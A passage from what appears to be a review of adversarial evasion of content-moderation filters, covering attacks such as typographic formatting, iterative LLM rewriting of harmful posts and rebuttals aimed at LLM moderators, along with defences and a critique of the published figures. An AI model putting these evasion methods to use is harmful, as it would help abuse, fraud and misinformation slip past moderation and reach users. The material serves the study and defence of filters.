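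An attacker who sees only a filter's decisions, not its scores, can't tell whether an edit brings a text closer to passing. In the earlier made-up example, only edits B and C together got a text past the filter. With scores, the attacker would see that A lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70 and B lowers it to 0.75. Without them, the attacker sees "blocked" for each single edit and for every pair except B and C. With 50 possible edits there are 1,225 pairs, and the attacker may have to try most of them.

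Attacks designed for these limits can start by changing the text so heavily that it passes, then undo as many changes as possible while it still passes. Trying to undo each of 20 changes once takes 20 queries. The approach is practical only if the attacker can find a heavily altered version that passes.

Submitting whole rewordings depends much less on the classifier's scores. The results of TREPAT's simpler version, such as changing 17% of decisions on rumours and 30% on news, may therefore better indicate what an attacker without scores could achieve. This is an inference from the attack's design, because the published tests gave every attack the score.

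The other way out is to search on a surrogate and send the real filter only finished candidates. If each candidate has a probability r of passing, and the candidates succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of m passes is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

Yuan and colleagues measured a 19% transfer rate from LSTM-type to BERT-type classifiers on news topics. At that rate, if candidates succeeded or failed independently, an attacker would have a 47% chance of getting at least one of three past the filter, and an 88% chance with ten. The real chances are lower, because candidates made from the same text on the same surrogate tend to fail together. The attacker also needs labelled examples that resemble the platform's, and learns little from a rejected post about how to improve the surrogate.

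### Tests on commercial moderation services

Researchers can test some commercial filters without using a social network, because their makers offer them as separate services. Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, was an early target. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini et al., 2017) showed that slight changes to abusive phrases could greatly lower their scores. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl et al., 2018) found that combining typing errors, changed word boundaries and added harmless words also worked against Perspective. Both results describe the service as it was at the time.

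*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, June 2026) tested thirteen current systems, including Perspective, services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, open moderation models such as Llama Guard, and general language models such as GPT-4o. The attack places a short abusive sentence inside a friendly review of, say, a hotel or a film, and uses layout and visible formatting to draw the reader's eye to it. The altered text can look very odd, since the attack succeeds as long as readers recognise the abuse and the filter doesn't.

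The researchers tested the two requirements separately. They first had 120 people compare 108 combinations of layout and formatting, and kept the 21 that made the abuse easiest to recognise. Another 250 people then looked for the abusive content in texts made with these 21, and the researchers kept the ten combinations in which at least 80% of participants had found it. They then submitted texts to the moderation systems, allowing either one attempt or up to three per text. The attack does not need a score, because it tries the next combination on the list whenever the answer is "unsafe".

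Detection rates fell sharply when attackers had a single attempt and used a combination that 92% of participants had recognised. Perspective caught 62% to 94% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the kind of abuse, but only 1% to 6% of the altered ones. Llama Guard 3's rate fell from at least 75% to zero. Microsoft's service had the highest rate in some categories but caught no more than 17% in any. By Yang and colleagues' own figures, 83% was the lowest evasion rate for any of the ten systems in the one-attempt test, although they describe the result as evasion of "up to" 83%. With three attempts, using combinations that at least 86% of participants had recognised, evasion reached 100% in the best case for the attacker.

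Much of this effect comes from adding harmless words, an old spammers' trick. The added words alone got about 70% of the texts past Perspective, and the formatting raised the rate to 99%.

The study also tested DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler against the same systems. Their evasion rates ranged from about 5% on one of Google's Gemini models to 62% on the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma, with about 32% on Perspective. These rates probably overstate how well the older attacks work, because the study counts any altered text that the system rates as safe as an evasion, even if the system had also rated the original as safe. Perspective had missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the category, so many of the evasions in its 32% may not have been caused by the attacks.

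The typographic attack's success on a social network is less certain. Participants knew that they were looking for harmful content, and Yang and colleagues accept that people pay less attention in everyday use. In surveys with only harmless texts, people reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so guessing doesn't explain the high recognition rates. But the nine out of ten attentive readers who can see an abusive message can also report it, and a human moderator would recognise it immediately. The researchers checked which formatting five platforms allow but didn't post anything on them. The attack still worked without highlighting, which some of the platforms don't support.

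### EvoHarmBench and posts that had already escaped

The evidence closest to real evasion comes from *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team collected 5,002 Chinese-language posts that moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms had missed until users reported them. The posts cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that lures users away from the platform. Professional moderators recorded what each post really meant and how its author had disguised it.

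The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises. For each group, a language model wrote a shared strategy and used it to rewrite all the posts. The moderation system under test decided whether to block each new version and gave a reason. Each new version was also compared with the original and scored from 0 to 1 for how well the harmful intent had survived. The language model then used the failures to revise the strategy, and the revision replaced the old strategy only if it achieved a higher score for the group. This process ran for twelve rounds. A rewritten post counted as a success if it passed the moderator and scored at least 0.5 for intent.

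The main moderators were seven large language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They missed 38.4% of the posts on average before any rewriting. After twelve rounds of rewriting, the attack's average success rate was 80.3%, ranging from 73.0% against Gemini to 88.8% against GLM 5.1. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise (62.5%) and pornography the easiest (91.7%).

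The 80.3% overstates what rewriting achieved, because it includes posts that the moderators would have passed anyway. Even if all of those posts, 38.4% of the collection, still counted as successes, the remaining 42 percentage points must come from the 61.6% that the moderators had caught, so rewriting got at least 68% of the caught posts through. The language models caught most of what the platforms had missed, and the 38.4% they passed isn't a normal error rate because every post in the collection had already fooled another filter.

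People checked 438 rewritten posts that had passed the filter. They found that 84% of those scored as successes still conveyed the harmful intent, as did 77% of those that the automatic comparison had rejected. Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rate of 80.3% is a conservative lower bound, but these figures don't quite support that. If these shares hold for the main results, 84% of the 80.3% gives about 67% of posts that pass and keep their intent. The other 19.7% can add at most 15 points, even if all of them passed. The total is therefore between 67% and 82%, which puts 80.3% near the top of the range.

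The attack also depends on a capable language model that complies with the request to rewrite posts. Against Gemini, rewriting with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded on 73.0% of posts and rewriting with the smaller Qwen3-32B on 39.9%. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the originals, so rewriting with the smaller model would have gained an attacker almost nothing. Rewriting with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 12.3%, mainly because the model refused, wrote harmless versions or returned warnings.

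Jian and colleagues tested whether the rewritten posts would work on a filter the attacker had never queried. They took 1,000 final versions made against each of three moderators and submitted them to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, roughly 66% to 73% of the rate against the original moderator. The unaltered posts are again a fairer baseline. GPT-5.5 missed 32% of the unaltered posts and 49% to 53% of the transferred ones, a gain of about 17 to 21 points, compared with 41 for a direct attack. For all three moderators, transferred posts achieved about two fifths to half of the direct gain. This contradicts the claim by Przybyła and colleagues, made in defence of publishing XARELLO, that adversarial examples work only against the classifier they were made for.

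The moderators in this test were general language models, not the platforms' own filters. Their instructions for each category included a warning not to block posts on weak evidence, which may have made them more lenient. They also returned an explanation with every decision, which the attack used to improve. Real authors don't get these explanations. The number of attempts is more realistic, at about 13 versions of each post, although a group of 22 posts needs nearly 290 submissions in total.

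### What only the platform can see

A platform may combine a moderation service's score with the age of the account, earlier violations, links, images and user reports, and it sets its own threshold. Outsiders usually can't tell whether software or a person removed a post. If the platform quietly shows a post to fewer people instead of removing it, even the post's author may believe it passed the filter.

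Experiments on live platforms could answer some of these questions, but Przybyła and colleagues reject such experiments. They argue that these would break the platforms' terms of service, be illegal in most countries and, when they succeeded, spread more misinformation.

Platforms could learn a lot from their own records without running any attacks. They can see how many users whose posts are blocked try again, how many attempts they make, how often an altered version passes, and how many people read it before it is removed. Platforms could also run old evasions through each new version of a filter to see how long an alteration keeps working.

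The Alibaba collection has some data of this kind, but it doesn't record failed attempts, so nobody can calculate how often the posters succeeded. It also includes only posts that users reported, so it would miss any evasion that no reader objected to, perhaps because the disguise was good or the audience was sympathetic.

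## What makes a filter harder to evade?

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. A platform can take these texts from its records of successful evasions, and a developer without such records can produce them by attacking their own classifier. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) calls adversarial training the most popular defence against altered text. Other defences clean up the text before classification, combine several classifiers, or restrict what an attacker can learn.

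### Adversarial training

Ideally, the developer would choose the classifier's parameters θ so that even the most damaging alteration of each training text does little harm:

minimise over θ: Σ max L(f_θ(x*), y)

Here L measures how wrong the classifier is, and the maximum is taken over all permitted alterations x* of a text x. Nobody can compute that maximum for text, so developers instead use whatever alterations an attack finds.

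Przybyła and colleagues did this once for the hardened RoBERTa model in InCrediblAE. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for one epoch (one pass through the training texts). Then they ran BERT-ATTACK on those texts and trained for a second epoch on the originals plus the successful alterations. For news, they attacked only 6,000 of the 60,235 articles to save computing power.

The table shows the share of decisions that each entry changed, for BERT and for the hardened model. The averages over the five domains are calculated from the published results.

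| Attack | Propaganda: BERT | Propaganda: hardened | Average: BERT | Average: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Palöri | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| TurQUaz | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| SINAI | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| TextTrojaners | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
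| OpenFact | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK lost about 54% of its success against the hardened model, while OpenFact lost almost none. The hardened model was trained on BERT-ATTACK, but its resistance seems to extend to some other attacks. TurQUaz and DeepWordBug lost about 62% and 53% of their success, even though they change characters, which BERT-ATTACK isn't designed to do. The entries that kept nearly all of their success had strong searches or better replacements. Perhaps the hardened model mainly defeats attacks that stop searching early.

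The figures also don't prove that the hardening was responsible, because the competition had no ordinary RoBERTa for comparison. RoBERTa differs from BERT in its pretraining and in how it splits text into tokens, and the organisers trained BERT for five epochs but the hardened RoBERTa for two. SINAI's results suggest that such differences may matter. In fact checking, its homoglyphs changed 97% of BERT's decisions and 50% of the hardened model's, but on news they changed 27% of BERT's and 41% of the hardened model's. Extra training on replaced words is unlikely to explain both results.

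In fact checking, the hardened model was no more robust than BERT even against BERT-ATTACK, which changed 79% of its decisions and 77% of BERT's. On news, where the organisers had attacked only a tenth of the training articles, BERT-ATTACK changed 67% of the hardened model's decisions, compared with 96% of BERT's. So the amount of altered training text doesn't explain where the hardened model was more robust than BERT.

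Hardening a model can make an attack more difficult even if it doesn't reduce the share of decisions the attack changes. On propaganda, TextTrojaners' BeamAttack kept its success rate against the hardened model but needed 10,287 queries per sentence, up from 4,097 against BERT, which would hinder an attacker with a limited number of attempts. The average semantic score of its successful attacks also fell from 0.71 to 0.55.

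*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends that attack and reports a success rate of over 99% across target classifiers, including the hardened RoBERTa. It also reports that the altered texts stay similar to the originals, but human judges had found that only 7% of the earlier version's fact-checking alterations kept their meaning.

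The competition's results don't include the hardened model's accuracy on unaltered texts. Nguyen-Son and colleagues measured this for four smaller classifiers of film reviews and news topics, which they retrained on texts altered by PWWS. Accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed, by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points. On altered film reviews, one classifier's accuracy rose from 22.9% to 89.6%. However, those reviews had been altered to fool the classifier before it was retrained, and a new search against the retrained classifier would probably have found new weaknesses. InCrediblAE allowed such a search, which may be why its results look so much worse.

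### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests this more directly, on a BERT filter for text messages. One version was trained on a few kinds of alteration and another on the full range, and both were tested on kinds the first had not seen. On five kinds related to those in its training, the narrowly trained version was at most 2.3 points worse than the fully trained one, and on two of them it was slightly better. The gap was 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 points for homoglyphs. The paper concludes that protection extends within a family of changes but not reliably beyond it. A small gap shows only that the wider training added little, and both versions could still be easy to evade.

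In a more hopeful result, *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) found that a detector trained on articles with altered sentiment also appeared to remain robust when articles imitated the style of a different news publisher. Both changes affect how the story is told, so they may belong to one family in the sense of the spam study. If so, the two results agree, and a platform needs training examples from every family it expects to face.

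### Larger models

In BODEGA's targeted tests, larger classifiers were not consistently harder to attack. Averaged over the four domains, the best attack scored 0.62 against the BiLSTM, 0.47 against BERT, 0.51 against Gemma 2B and 0.45 against Gemma 7B. The BiLSTM, the smallest classifier, was clearly the easiest to attack, but the other three had similar scores. BERT was the hardest to attack on propaganda, fact checking and rumours. Gemma 7B had the lowest average because of its good result on news.

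BODEGA's developers suggest that smaller models may be better suited to filters that face determined adversaries. The evidence is weak, since BERT leads Gemma 7B by only 0.03 on propaganda and 0.05 on rumours, but it does count against choosing a larger model as a defence.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The attack, GCG, uses gradients, so it needs the classifier's weights. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and on one task size made no difference. But larger models gained more robustness from each example in adversarial training, so size may help an operator who also trains the model this way.

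The robustness of reward models, which score the answers of other language models, can vary irregularly with size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting sentences worked better the larger the model was, but the 3-billion-parameter version was generally the most robust across the attacks.

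General language models are now also used as moderators, and unlike a BERT classifier, they are vulnerable to attackers who argue with them. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests rebuttals that dispute the correct verdict the way a human annotator would. The table shows GPT-5.1's accuracy on two hate-speech datasets before and after a rebuttal that gave a reason.

| Dataset | Hateful posts: before | Hateful posts: after | Harmless posts: before | Harmless posts: after |
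|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 77.7% | 67.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| IHC | 75.7% | 68.2% | 76.8% | 50.0% |

The rebuttals let more hateful posts through, but they reduced accuracy more on harmless posts. The models' accuracy before the attack also poorly predicted how well they resisted it. This is consistent with the Alibaba team's results, in which rewriting got most posts past models that were much newer and larger than those in BODEGA.

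### Cleaning up characters and spelling

A filter can also undo some alterations before it classifies the text. Normalisation replaces known homoglyphs with ordinary letters, removes invisible characters and rejoins split words. If N is the cleaning step, the filter's decision is f(N(x)). Whenever the cleaning turns the altered text and the original into the same string, the attacker gains nothing at all:

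N(x*) = N(x), and therefore f(N(x*)) = f(N(x))

Undoing changes to characters and spaces before classification works with any classifier and requires no retraining. It would remove the kind of edits that people judged most favourably in InCrediblAE, where the three entries that most often preserved meaning all relied at least partly on such changes.

Reversing character substitutions is difficult because many characters have more than one legitimate use. SINAI's homoglyphs include the digit "1" for the letter "l", but a rule that always turned "1" into "l" would corrupt any year or price containing a 1 in a fact-checking text. A rule that turned Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble Russian posts unless it applied only to words that mix the two alphabets.

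Spelling correction can replace an altered word with the wrong one, since "Texm" could be a misspelling of "Team", "Text" or "Term". It may also wrongly correct surnames, slang and newly coined insults, some of which an abuse filter needs to detect. Neither method helps when an attacker replaces "Despite" with "Given", because both words are spelled correctly.

In a small experiment reported in *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a public collection of text messages. It classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly and caught 66 of 71 spam messages. The researchers then altered a few spam messages in fixed steps, replacing letters with digits, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase. The filter still caught every altered message that it had caught before. This is weak evidence about real attacks, because no program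 searched for changes that would work.

The filter had missed one of these messages even before it was altered. Replacing some of its letters with digits raised its spam probability from near 0 to near 1, and when Hummel and colleagues normalised the text, the probability fell back to near 0. Odd spelling is a sign of spam, and normalisation had removed it. A filter could keep that signal by scoring the text both before and after normalisation and acting on the higher score, but this would cause more false alarms.

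### Voting among classifiers

An alteration that fools one classifier often fails against another, so an operator can run several and combine their votes. SEPP, a system by Nguyen-Son and colleagues, uses disagreement between classifiers to correct predictions. In their example, the PWWS attack replaced "script" with "hand" and "ace" with "genius" in a negative film review. The targeted classifier, a convolutional network, then gave the review a 0.68 probability of being positive, while the other four gave it 0.11, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.33. One small network uses these differences to identify the targeted classifier, and another decides whether that classifier is wrong. If it is, SEPP uses the average of the others, here about 0.22, and classifies the review as negative again.

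The table compares the accuracy of these defences in two of the tests. The attacks targeted the convolutional network on the long film reviews and BERT on the short ones.

| Defence | Long reviews: unaltered | Long reviews: altered by PWWS | Short reviews: unaltered | Short reviews: altered by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 22.9% | 88.6% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial training | 88.4% | 89.6% | 88.6% | 54.5% |
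| Averaged probabilities | 95.0% | 92.6% | 87.5% | 58.0% |
| Majority vote | 96.0% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 43.2% |
| SEPP | 96.6% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 63.4% |

On long reviews, the combinations also improved accuracy on unaltered reviews, mostly because they added better classifiers to a weak one. RoBERTa, one of the five, reached 96.5% on its own. The victim and RoBERTa together classified 95.7% of the altered reviews correctly, more than SEPP with all five. The gains are smaller on short reviews. Nearly all the percentages there are multiples of 1/88, so the test set probably had only about 88 texts.

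The larger problem is that both tests used attacks aimed at a single classifier. An attacker facing a real filter would see the answer of the whole group of classifiers and search for a text that the group misclassifies.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) tested voting in the same way. They trained ten LSTM classifiers of film reviews that differed in the length of their word vectors, from 100 to 1,100 numbers, and attacked each with a method based on TextFooler. They report that a classifier was right on an average of 27% of the texts altered to fool it, and on 77% of those altered to fool one of the other nine.

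A vote among three classifiers with different vector lengths was right on 78% of the altered texts, and a vote among five on 77%. Voting did no better than a single classifier that the attacker hadn't targeted. On tweets, both votes were right 71% of the time, and such a single classifier 72%. Texts altered to fool one of these classifiers often fail to fool another, but this helps an operator only while the attacker is searching against a classifier other than the one in use. Voting among k classifiers also takes k times the memory. It didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews, where the two votes reached 95% and 97% and the single classifiers between 91% and 95%.

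### Detecting altered texts

A filter can flag a text as probably altered and send it to a person instead of correcting the decision itself. People are not good at spotting such texts unaided. In a test by Nguyen-Son and colleagues with 50 pairs of reviews, eleven raters distinguished altered texts from originals with 62.1% accuracy and hardly agreed with one another.

On long film reviews altered to fool the convolutional network, SEPP recognised altered texts with 96.3% accuracy, and fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet reached 93% to 95%. But the attack, PWWS, reuses word replacements. A replacement in one text appeared in about 1,544 training texts on average, so a detector could memorise the most common ones. When the researchers generated texts without repeated replacements, the three fine-tuned models dropped to between 50% and 51%, no better than guessing, while SEPP still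 reached 89.6% and an ordinary majority vote 89.1%. The training set had also shrunk from about 26,500 texts to 1,700, which may explain part of the drop. The 91.7% that Asthana and colleagues reported for their detector may also depend on repeated replacements.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when altered texts are rare. Suppose one post in 1,000 is altered and the detector is right 96% of the time on both altered and unaltered posts. Out of 100,000 posts, it would flag 96 altered ones and 3,996 unaltered ones, so about 2% of the flagged posts would be altered.

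*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes how an attacker can change a text so that a detector reports an attack while the classifier still labels the text correctly. In tests on four datasets with three detectors and four classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or rose. A moderator who keeps seeing alarms over correctly classified posts may begin to ignore the detector, and could then miss a real attack.

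### Guarantees by randomised smoothing

All the defences so far rest on tests, and a better attack may always come along. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for a limited set of changes. The filter creates many randomly altered copies of the text, classifies each one and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(T(x)) = c]

where T(x) is a random copy. For *CERT-ED* (2024), T deletes each token independently with probability p.

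The guarantee follows from a short argument. If an attacker changes one token, the random deletion removes that token with probability p, and the copies are then the same as they would have been without the attack. If he changes r tokens, deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ. The attack can therefore shift the probability of any answer by at most 1 − pʳ. With two classes, the decision can't change as long as

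P − (1 − pʳ) > 0.5

where P is the winning class's probability for the text in front of the filter.

The table shows this for P = 0.98, a high value chosen for illustration. The last two columns give the average number of words left in a copy for texts as long as BODEGA's average propaganda sentence (24 words) and average news article (709 words). They assume that each word is one token.

| Deletion probability p | Guaranteed token changes | Words left of 24 | Words left of 709 |
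|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 12 | 355 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 5 | 142 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 2 | 71 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 1 | 35 |

A useful guarantee requires the classifier to work from a small part of the text. That may be possible for a long partisan article, which repeats its message, but hardly for a single sentence. In practice, P would be much lower than 0.98 when only two words of a sentence remain, so the guarantee would shrink or disappear. The classifier also loses ordinary accuracy because it sees so little of the text.

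The filter can't calculate P exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample of copies. Classifying 1,000 copies takes 1,000 times as much computation as classifying one. Because the limit is an estimate, the guarantee holds only with the chosen level of confidence.

*CluCERT* (2025) instead makes its copies by replacing randomly chosen words with similar ones. This preserves more of the sentence for the classifier, but the method is still meant for attacks that change a few words. Neither method offers much protection against TREPAT's rewordings of whole sentences if they exceed the limit. Homoglyphs can also reach the limit quickly, because one lookalike letter may split a word into several tokens.

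The guarantee also ensures only that the decision stays the same, so a filter that wrongly passes a text is guaranteed to keep passing close variants of it. Some small changes should change the decision. For example, BERT-ATTACK made a true claim false by changing the release year of *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. A fact-checking classifier that is guaranteed to keep its decision after any one-token change to the original claim must give both versions the same label.

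### Fewer attempts and no scores

Przybyła and colleagues call limited access to the classifier the first barrier against attacks, since the best entries in InCrediblAE needed hundreds or thousands of queries per text. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) notes that commercial misinformation detectors typically limit queries and charge for each one. It also notes that attacks given only the classifier's decision often need more queries than those given its score. Limiting queries and withholding the score don't change the classifier, so they don't reduce its accuracy.

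Limits on access to the filter help more against some attacks than others. A limit of 50 queries stopped BERT-ATTACK on news articles but not TREPAT, and an attacker who prepares texts on another model needs very few queries to the real filter. Limits on access therefore work best against attacks that rely on long searches, such as BeamAttack. Hardening the filter seems to make those searches even longer, so the two defences should strengthen each other.

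A platform could also compare each new post with those it has recently blocked. The closer an author stays to the original wording, the easier the next attempt is to recognise. But posts that quote a blocked post to refute it would look much the same.

### Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was not designed to overcome it. In a companion experiment, Hummel and colleagues altered pictures of digits until a classifier's accuracy fell from 98.63% to 32.47%. Rounding the brightness of each pixel to one of 16 levels raised accuracy to 46.56%. But they had altered the pictures before adding the rounding, so they had not chosen changes that would survive it. They present the result only as an illustration and cite earlier work by Carlini and Wagner, who showed that many apparent defences fail against stronger or better adapted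 attacks.

For text, a fair test depends on the defence:

- After adversarial training, the attack has to search against the retrained classifier, as the teams in InCrediblAE could do during the last week.
- Against normalisation, it should use only edits that remain after the cleaning.
- Against a vote, it should treat the group's combined answer as the victim's output.
- Against a detector d, which returns 1 for a suspicious text, it has to find an x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x) and d(x*) = 0.

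The published results for SEPP and for voting among LSTM classifiers are upper limits on the protection these defenses give, because the attacker searched against one classifier and didn't know about the others. The InCrediblAE results for the hardened RoBERTa look weaker but are more trustworthy.

Test results should also include how much effort the attacker made. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attack success rose smoothly with the computing power used, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's effort. For a filter, the natural measure of effort is the number of queries. A platform could measure how many blocked texts get through after 10, 50 and 1,000 attempts, and compare those figures with the number of attempts its own limits allow.

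A defence that improves a filter's overall results may leave abuse of some groups almost as easy to disguise as before. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) covers toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, as well as Llama Guard 2, and breaks down results by the group that a text is about, with 20 groups in one dataset and 13 in another. The classifiers' vulnerability varied substantially between groups, and so did the benefit of suppressing the parts of the network responsible for that vulnerability.
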